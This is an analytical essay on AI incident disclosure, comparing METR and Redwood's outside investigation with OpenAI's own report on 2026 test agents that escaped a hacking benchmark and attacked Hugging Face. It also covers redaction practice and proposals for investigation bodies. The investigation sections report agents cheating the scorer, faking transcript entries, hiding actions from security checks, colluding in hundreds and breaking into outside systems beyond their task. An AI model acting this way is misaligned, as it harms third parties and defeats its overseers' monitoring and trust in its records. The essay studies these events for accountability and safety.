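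California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services receives these reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, it must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

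New York modelled its amended RAISE Act on California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, and they do not have to publish individual reports of serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
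|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | State officials | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for the most capable general-purpose models |
| What stays confidential | Individual incident reports | Probably individual incident reports | Trade secrets, source code and other protected information |
| What the public will receive | Annual report with anonymised totals | Annual report | No guaranteed incident report |
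| When | From January 2027 | After the law takes effect in January 2027 | No date |

OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. As The Next Web points out, this qualifies OpenAI's complaint that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm, starting when it becomes aware of the event. Those reports go to the AI Office, so a company could meet every deadline without the public hearing of the event.

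The Californian report will probably be of limited use to researchers. If it records three cases in which a model deceived its developer, readers will learn that this happens, but not whether the cases had the same cause or whether another developer's agents might fail in the same way. Because the report covers so few developers, officials may also have to keep the descriptions vague so that readers can't guess which company was involved.

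SB 53 has a useful rule about redactions in the documents it requires developers to publish, which are their safety frameworks and certain reports on new models. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the full text for five years. The rule does not cover incident reports, which developers never have to publish.

### What a redaction statement can tell readers

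METR, one of the two organisations that reviewed the Hugging Face incident, has used redaction statements for several years. Most accompany assessments of models or of companies' safety claims rather than incident investigations, but the developer has similar powers over the text. The statements vary in detail. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of it had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a single sentence to the same effect. In its review of Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) assessed five redactions individually and checked whether Anthropic had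 labelled each correctly.

In a review from 20 October 2026, METR assessed a section of an Anthropic report on the risks of misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with an especially clear statement that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process, though they did make minor changes after Anthropic's comments, for instance to clarify the wording.

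A reader who trusts METR now knows from the statement which powers Anthropic held and how it used them. The reviewers may still have written more cautiously because they knew about the veto. They had also seen only Anthropic's internal risk report and described their work as relatively lightweight, so the absence of redactions is little evidence of what they would have found in the company's other records.

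A veto removes the redaction statement along with the report, so readers may not learn that the company used it. If a company allows ten reviews and vetoes three of the reports, readers will find seven reports, each with a truthful statement that the company did not use its veto. To notice the other three, they would need a public list of the reviews that had begun.

Anthropic gave up the veto in its next arrangement with METR, announced five days before the October review came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a METR team. Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood") reports that six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance,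 such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

The first results were much more heavily redacted than the October review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

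The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of openness unless the reader also knows how much evidence the investigators saw. The October review had fewer redactions than the November assessment, but the November team had seen far more, including material that Anthropic had reason to protect.

METR's access also revealed that a sentence in the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was true but could mislead. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told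 readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Reviewers can make the effect of comments visible by publishing two versions. METR (2026) did this after reviewing an earlier Anthropic report from February. It released its review of the text as first received and an updated review that allowed for Anthropic's planned changes. It explained the differences in an appendix and advised readers to use the original review. Among other problems, METR had found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. If METR had released only the updated review, readers might not have learned what Anthropic originally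 got wrong.

A redaction statement covers only material that somebody put into a draft or showed to the reviewers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not cover whether Anthropic was right to leave some evidence out entirely. Such a statement is therefore good evidence of how a report was edited, but much weaker evidence of how the company chose what to disclose.

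### Reasons for secrecy

Unfixed security flaws are the clearest reason to withhold details from a published incident report. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, staff who find a flaw in someone else's software generally report it privately to the owner and avoid public trackers by default. If a report explained how an agent got into a server while the flaw was still unfixed, criminals could get in the same way. This reason mostly expires once the affected organisations have fixed the flaw, so it justifies delaying publication more than withholding the details permanently.

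Trade secrets last longer. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. But many failures begin in training, so a report on an agent that learned to cheat may have to explain which behaviour the developer rewarded. A competitor could use that explanation to avoid the same failure or to build a better model.

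Privacy is easier to protect without hiding the cause. Other hospitals could learn from the cancelled scans without the patients' names.

Compulsory publication might also make companies less willing to look for incidents. METR acknowledged in a preliminary note on transparency that disclosure could discourage developers from discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. This objection seems serious for AI, because developers find many incidents only by searching their old transcripts. OpenAI's 19 cases show that a company will sometimes volunteer unflattering findings, but OpenAI was free to leave out any it thought too damaging.

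Withholding evidence for these reasons also holds back the researchers who never see it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because auditors need a settled standard, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test merely because its training taught it to game the test. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from those judgements if the basis for them stays hidden.

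The November assessment supports her argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain what to make of it. Outsiders might have thought of a better interpretation or a further test. They can read METR's conclusion, but they can't reuse most of the work behind it.

### A full report for officials

A common compromise is to give regulators the full report and the public a redacted one. Anthropic's dealings with a British parliamentary committee suggest that companies may not accept this voluntarily. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee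 the unredacted report or the omitted information (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

This is only a partial test, because a parliamentary committee is not a regulator and often works in public, and the assessment did not concern an incident. Anthropic might be more willing to share the evidence with an agency that has secure offices and a legal duty of confidence. Still, a company that shares its files with an evaluator it has chosen may refuse to give them to elected officials, so the compromise probably requires a law.

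With such a law, the compromise would let officials order a repair, compare failures at different developers and warn an organisation whose server an agent had entered. They could do all of this without making the method of attack public.

A few officials would be much less likely than a large group of researchers to notice a mistake in the report itself. Suppose a full report contains a subtle error that each qualified reader has a 5% chance of spotting. Four officials reading independently would have a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, chance of finding it. If fifty outside researchers also read the report, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.95⁵⁴, or about 94%. The real difference would be smaller, because experts with similar training tend to miss the same things. But few governments have many people who can read agent transcripts well, and those people will have other reports to read.

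The officials may also have their own reasons to withhold a finding, particularly if it concerns a government system or a regulator's slow response. Australia's government, for instance, has not published the findings of its review of the Medicare breach, and outsiders can't judge whether national security requires withholding them. An outside reviewer with access to the full file could help if the law let the reviewer say whether a redaction is justified, as METR's October terms allow it to do. The public would then at least know when officials had removed something important without good reason, even if the reviewer could not reveal what it was.

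## The reviews of the 2026 AI agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated the incident and, while its inquiry was still running, allowed three outside researchers to investigate too. The two resulting reports cover the same event under different terms, so comparing them gives some idea of what each one's scope left out.

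OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and soon came under pressure to say more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying OpenAI was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details that others in the industry could study.

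### Seven questions and what they left out

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed terms with the company on 29 July and reported four weeks later. Six of their seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The table summarises the answers in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

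| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were any unintended for release? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve tasks in a hacking test called ExploitGym, using only the flaw specified in each task. Later they also took assignments from one another |
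| What happened, in what order? | Agents improvised a message board on 8 July. About 1,200 used it, and about 700 joined the attack, which peaked on 11 July |
| How did the agents reason? | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mostly from the automated scorer and security checks, and only rarely from people |
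| Did they work together? | Yes. Hundreds divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others |
| Did the test itself contribute? (added by OpenAI) | Yes. Many tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

Most of these questions are about what the agents did and thought. Those about the instructions and the test cover conditions that people created, but none are about why OpenAI's staff made their decisions.

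In answering the question OpenAI added, the investigators criticized OpenAI as well as the test, which outside researchers had designed. They pointed out that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them enough budget to run for days. This criticism weakens the suspicion that OpenAI added the question to blame the test. Other developers can use the answer by looking for impossible tasks before they start a test.

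OpenAI also set the period to be investigated. It began on 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to an internal service, and ended on 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. These limits are reasonable for an inquiry into this attack, although the terms did not allow the investigators to confirm OpenAI's claim about 26 June. Nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gave the dates as 7 to 13 July, which fits the evidence better than the remit. OpenAI's dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July.

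The terms also excluded several subjects. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. They also did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

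Some of these exclusions had practical grounds. Security staff at both companies were already tracing the extent of the compromise, and three researchers could not have repeated that work in six days. The researchers would have needed to test the main model in other situations to find out whether the agents would have done something worse, but OpenAI had locked it away.

The most serious omission for readers was probably the broader pattern. OpenAI described the incident in its technical report as "an outlier scenario". Neither of the two reports mentions the Medicare breach, which OpenAI already knew about when they came out. Wijk and colleagues did say in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers had told them that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Readers who missed the footnote and concluded from the omission that the behaviour was isolated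 would have been wrong, since most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June.

### The evidence and the AI that read it

The main records OpenAI supplied were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times.

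The team could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just led an attack, but it meant that the team could not rerun an agent's task with one condition changed. Their account of why the agents acted therefore depends heavily on what the agents wrote. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so such tests may still be possible later.

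METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators estimated was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. Few outside researchers could afford that from their own budgets. A developer could therefore limit an investigation of this size by offering less free computing.

The investigators needed so much computing because they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, from which they picked passages to check by hand. They caught several errors, including a large amount of data left out of an early figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case of straightforward deception, its first analysis did not clearly describe the agent's behaviour as deceptive, and its second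 suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack. The investigators noticed no specific case of it lying to them, but acknowledged that they could have missed one. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk. Hugging Face, for example, was already using open-source models to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI's security staff contacted it, according to OpenAI (2026). Investigators could run such a model on a developer's premises without sending the developer's transcripts to a competitor. Even having a second model read a sample of the transcripts, with a person settling disagreements, would give some idea of how much the choice of model affects the findings.

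### What changed between the three visits

OpenAI planned a single visit but invited the investigators back twice, and their report has a detailed timeline of what they received and learned on each visit. The three visits are close to a natural experiment, because the same three people worked on the same questions with more evidence each time.

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
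| Dates | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 285 | The same 285 | About 1,300 in total |
| Share of the agents' relevant activity | Unknown at the time | Roughly 30% | A little over 90% |
| State of the findings | No confident conclusions | A better grasp of the agents' ethical reasoning and kinds of message, but not of how sophisticated their teamwork was | The order of events, the large joint projects and the faked transcript entries |

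OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for studying the attack, but they cannot show how many agents stayed out of it. The full record of the message board did not arrive until late on the last day of the first visit.

On 3 August the investigators proposed using a much wider set of data. They also offered to go ahead with what they had, as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect the rest.

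During the second visit the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the test, with around 300 messages about the attack, and found the writers of roughly 30%. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main board.

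The investigators repeated the test and linked 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the new set. If 5% of all messages had come from missing agents, they would have linked 99 or more only about 4% of the time. They could be fairly confident, then, that they had nearly all the relevant agents, although many transcripts lacked small parts.

Other investigators could use this test whenever two records of the same events exist, so that they don't have to take a company's word that it has handed over everything. The test would be stronger if someone outside the company held one of the records. Here both came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not completely rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it.

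Several conclusions changed once the set was nearly complete. The investigators had first thought that a name that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. They could also trace how individual projects had developed and count participants. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

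The investigators also discovered the faked transcript entries on the third visit, but the extra transcripts may not have been the reason. They found fakes in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. At the same rate, about 20 of the first 285 would have contained some, and an earlier search for deception had missed them. The investigators came across the first examples when they followed up that search, and then wrote a new one specifically for tampering. More time and a more specific search may therefore have mattered as much as more data. The effect of the extra transcripts is also hard to isolate because OpenAI let the investigators use its models ten times as fast on the third visit as on the first.

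Some findings needed much less evidence. The conclusion that agents often knew the attack was outside their task is based partly on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, and the later material did not overturn it. A small sample can establish that something happened, but it is much less reliable for estimating how common it was or identifying which agents led it.

If OpenAI had not offered a third visit, the public would probably have received an honest report that admitted large gaps but did not mention that agents had faked parts of their records. OpenAI did not have to offer the visit. It may have done so because the investigators had recorded exactly what was missing and its own larger test confirmed they were right.

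### What OpenAI found about itself

OpenAI's report covers much of what the outside investigators had to leave out, including the warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents then overloaded an internal service, which failed on 4 July. Staff opened a security incident the next day, found that agents had gained administrator access, repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

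Staff at OpenAI had connected the message board with the test eight days before the July response began. OpenAI said in its summary of the findings that the leaders of the response had not been aware of the board or understood its significance. Its reports do not explain why the information did not reach them. OpenAI also said that it was still reviewing its processes, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

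An accident board would probably have started with that failure of communication. The terms of METR and Redwood's investigation excluded the subject, even though the June alert and the July response both fell within the dates it covered. A longer period would have included the May sighting, but the investigators would still not have been allowed to ask what OpenAI's staff did about it.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. It found that agents had sometimes been rewarded after cheating or breaking into off-limits parts of their environment, which made such behaviour more likely. Such attempts became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. These findings reflect badly on OpenAI, so it had little reason to exaggerate them. But the graph of agents probing their environment covers only part of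 one run, and no outsider was responsible for checking whether that part was typical.

The two reports support each other on the role of impossible tasks. METR and Redwood had an estimate from ExploitGym's designers that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI could add results from its own models, which had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence of a link between impossible tasks and use of the board, although agents with very hard tasks also tend to run for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

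The report is less convincing about the fixes. According to OpenAI, its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to make its monitoring better at recognising such behaviour in old transcripts. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

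An alert is also only useful if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An outside investigator could test whether they do so when a pause would delay an important experiment, but METR and Redwood's terms did not cover the planned repairs.

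### CrowdStrike's part

OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. In July, OpenAI said that CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's, and of the effects on third parties. According to the technical report, the advisers also helped identify changes in technology, policies and procedures.

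It also describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that this arrangement is common after cyberattacks, though OpenAI may have had reasons for it other than confidentiality. The arrangement leaves readers with only OpenAI's word for what CrowdStrike confirmed. The technical report includes no separate findings from the firm, no list of the claims it checked, and no indication of whether it disagreed with any.

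| Question | METR and Redwood | OpenAI's own report | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do to Hugging Face? | Yes, but relied on the two companies for some technical details | Yes | Helped to validate OpenAI's account |
| How did the agents reason and cooperate? | Yes, in detail | Yes, more briefly | Not part of its described role |
| How far did the compromise extend? | Excluded | Yes | Helped to validate OpenAI's account |
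| Why were early warnings missed? | Excluded | Only partly | Not part of its described role |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Excluded | Yes, with no outside check | Not part of its described role |
| Was there a broader pattern? | Excluded, apart from a footnote | Some earlier events, but not the Medicare breach | Effects on third parties only |
| Will the repairs work? | Excluded | Its own tests and predictions | Advised on changes |

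CrowdStrike may have seen more of OpenAI's network than METR and Redwood did. Its work is still weaker evidence for the public, because without a published method, outsiders have little basis for challenging a statement that an expert agreed.

### Why the agents attacked

The clearest benefit of a second set of investigators was a better account of the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote in its first announcement, on 21 July, that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". According to this account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

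METR and Redwood found that within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task. They held the answers back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on a check of how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

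These accounts differ partly in emphasis. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

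OpenAI's August publications contain both explanations. The technical report says the agents tried to steal solutions, while the summary also describes agents that already had the right answer and continued because of the check they imagined. OpenAI said the outside work had informed its own analysis, so that work may have contributed to this change.

The right fix depends on the agents' motive. Storing the answers more securely can help if agents only want answers, but it would have done little here, because the agents already had them and were trying to deceive whoever marked the test. A developer would do better to remove impossible tasks, give agents an acceptable way to report that a task cannot be done, and stop rewarding cheating during training.

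METR and Redwood also searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to what was going on. They found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. No security log would have recorded this reasoning. A developer could quickly give agents a channel for reporting problems and test whether they use it.

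### Redactions and the next invitation

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording for each redaction so that readers would at least know something was missing.

The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They marked each paraphrase and any part whose meaning they were unsure of. The limit still removed some evidence. For example, the investigators wrote that an agent seemed uncertain whether a deception would work, but they did not quote or paraphrase its reasoning, because the passage was not among the 30 and they did not understand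 it well enough to restate it. Limiting the number of quotations is also a crude way to protect secrets, because harmless quotations count toward the limit too.

OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. This did not prevent the investigators from answering any of their seven questions, because the terms already excluded the origins of the behaviour. It does make it harder for others to use the report to study those origins.

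The company also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they admitted knowing that a report uncomfortable for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims.

The earlier cases offered little direct evidence that investigators who depend on a company let this affect what they write. Here the investigators say that it did, at least in their wording and in what they chose to include. They had taken no fee, but they wanted future access for themselves and others, which only developers can grant. The admission makes their report more trustworthy in one respect, because people who wanted to hide such an influence would not have mentioned it, but readers still can't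 tell which sentences it affected. METR dealt with this problem in an earlier review of Anthropic by publishing both the original and the revised assessment. Investigators could do the same with an incident report once the developer has removed its secrets.

### Was it a good precedent?

Wijk and colleagues had good reason to call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. OpenAI brought them in while it was still working out what had happened, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions, and extended the work when they showed that the evidence was incomplete. Readers can also see the terms of the investigation, which they usually can't when a company hires its investigators.

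Critics were more concerned with what remained unanswered. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) asked whether the models had reached the "critical" level of danger in OpenAI's own risk policy. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading of the policy they had. OpenAI did not answer and pointed to its forthcoming technical report. That report mentions the policy only when it describes who oversees safety at the company, and the issue was not among METR and Redwood's seven questions. Neither investigation, therefore, addressed whether OpenAI had crossed its own red line.

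Forlini noticed that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, and METR and Redwood only summarised the instructions. Another developer would want to compare the wording, because OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its public products. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which had come out in July with lines of code and evidence from its systems, so the victim of an attack can sometimes publish details that the company responsible prefers to summarise.

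An opinion piece excerpted in OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* made a broader complaint, that everyone responsible for advanced AI, including governments, researchers and the companies, was unprepared for "what's already here". This criticism is aimed less at the investigators than at the situation they described, but it points to another gap. Neither report examined what any public authority knew, or could have done, before or during the attack. The Chemical Safety Board covered the regulator as well as the companies when it investigated the Macondo blowout, but nobody was responsible for doing that here.

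Cotra, one of the three investigators, also wanted more than voluntary access. She called for "rules of the road" that apply to every company and are enforced uniformly and fairly, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). According to the same article, her team concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May.

Whether this is a good precedent probably depends on which part of it other developers copy. If they give outsiders similar access, outsiders will be able to correct a company's first account of an incident, as they did here with the agents' motive. But a company could copy only the limits on scope, and cite this case to justify excluding its safeguards, its staff's decisions and any wider pattern from an investigation it calls independent.

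### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

When a developer reviews its own incidents, the result depends on which transcripts it searches and what it searches for. This applies to the assurance Anthropic gave the Australian parliament about its own transcripts. METR and Redwood's first set of transcripts at OpenAI was far from complete, and their first search for deception missed the faked entries. A developer that reports finding nothing should therefore say how many runs it searched, how it chose them, and how often its method detects known cases.

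If Anthropic lets outsiders investigate a future incident, its October arrangement with METR would be a better starting point than OpenAI's terms, which let OpenAI remove anything that was not public. However, METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, which shows that better terms do not guarantee a fuller text.

Britain's AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it when they note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. AISI was investigating its own testing, so it had some of the same conflict of interest as OpenAI. But it does not sell the models, so it has less reason to protect their reputation than its own. It can also run models from several developers in the same test environment. If agents from different companies misbehave there in the same way, the cause is unlikely to be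 one company's training run. Such comparisons would help to show whether the behaviour is part of a broader pattern, a question that OpenAI's terms excluded and that no investigation of a single developer can fully answer.

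## Scoping rules that would make AI incident reports informative

On 28 July 2026, the day before METR and Redwood agreed their terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions for outsiders to answer after an AI agent misbehaves, according to METR's *Updates*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* divides the questions into two groups. The first covers the misbehaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers root causes: whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

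METR had a good list of questions but no way to make OpenAI accept it. Its terms with OpenAI kept most of the questions about the misbehaviour and dropped all of those about root causes.

### Who has proposed what

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar events. For some cases, METR also suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. None of the questions The Decoder lists is about why staff missed or dismissed a warning, although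 interviews could easily cover that.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) also covers the Hugging Face attack, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents.

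Other proposals would embed outside evaluators in AI companies before an incident occurs. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

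Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September. The evaluators' duties would include reporting incidents and checking that the company follows its own safety practices. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR's approach to these assessments, published on 14 October, allows METR to disclose whether a company redacted its report and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

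OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. METR, for example, may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for what it does). OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

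These are assessments of models and safeguards, not incident investigations. But evaluators who already have laptops and passwords could start work on the day of an incident, when most of the logs still exist.

CSET, which also wants an independent investigative agency, starts with reporting. It proposes mandatory reports from companies, alongside voluntary reports and reports from the public. All would contain the same basic information: the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues also propose a reporting template, along with guidelines on monitoring. The monitoring matters because a company can't fill in a template from records it never kept. A common template also lets researchers compare many events, which they can't do with a few long investigations that each answer different questions.

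Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new federal agency as part of a five-step plan that also includes certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. An agency that both certified models and investigated their failures would have the same conflict of interest as the Minerals Management Service, which approved BP's procedure at the Macondo well and then helped investigate the blowout. Congress could avoid that conflict by giving investigations to a separate body, as it does for aviation.

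### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks that by that standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

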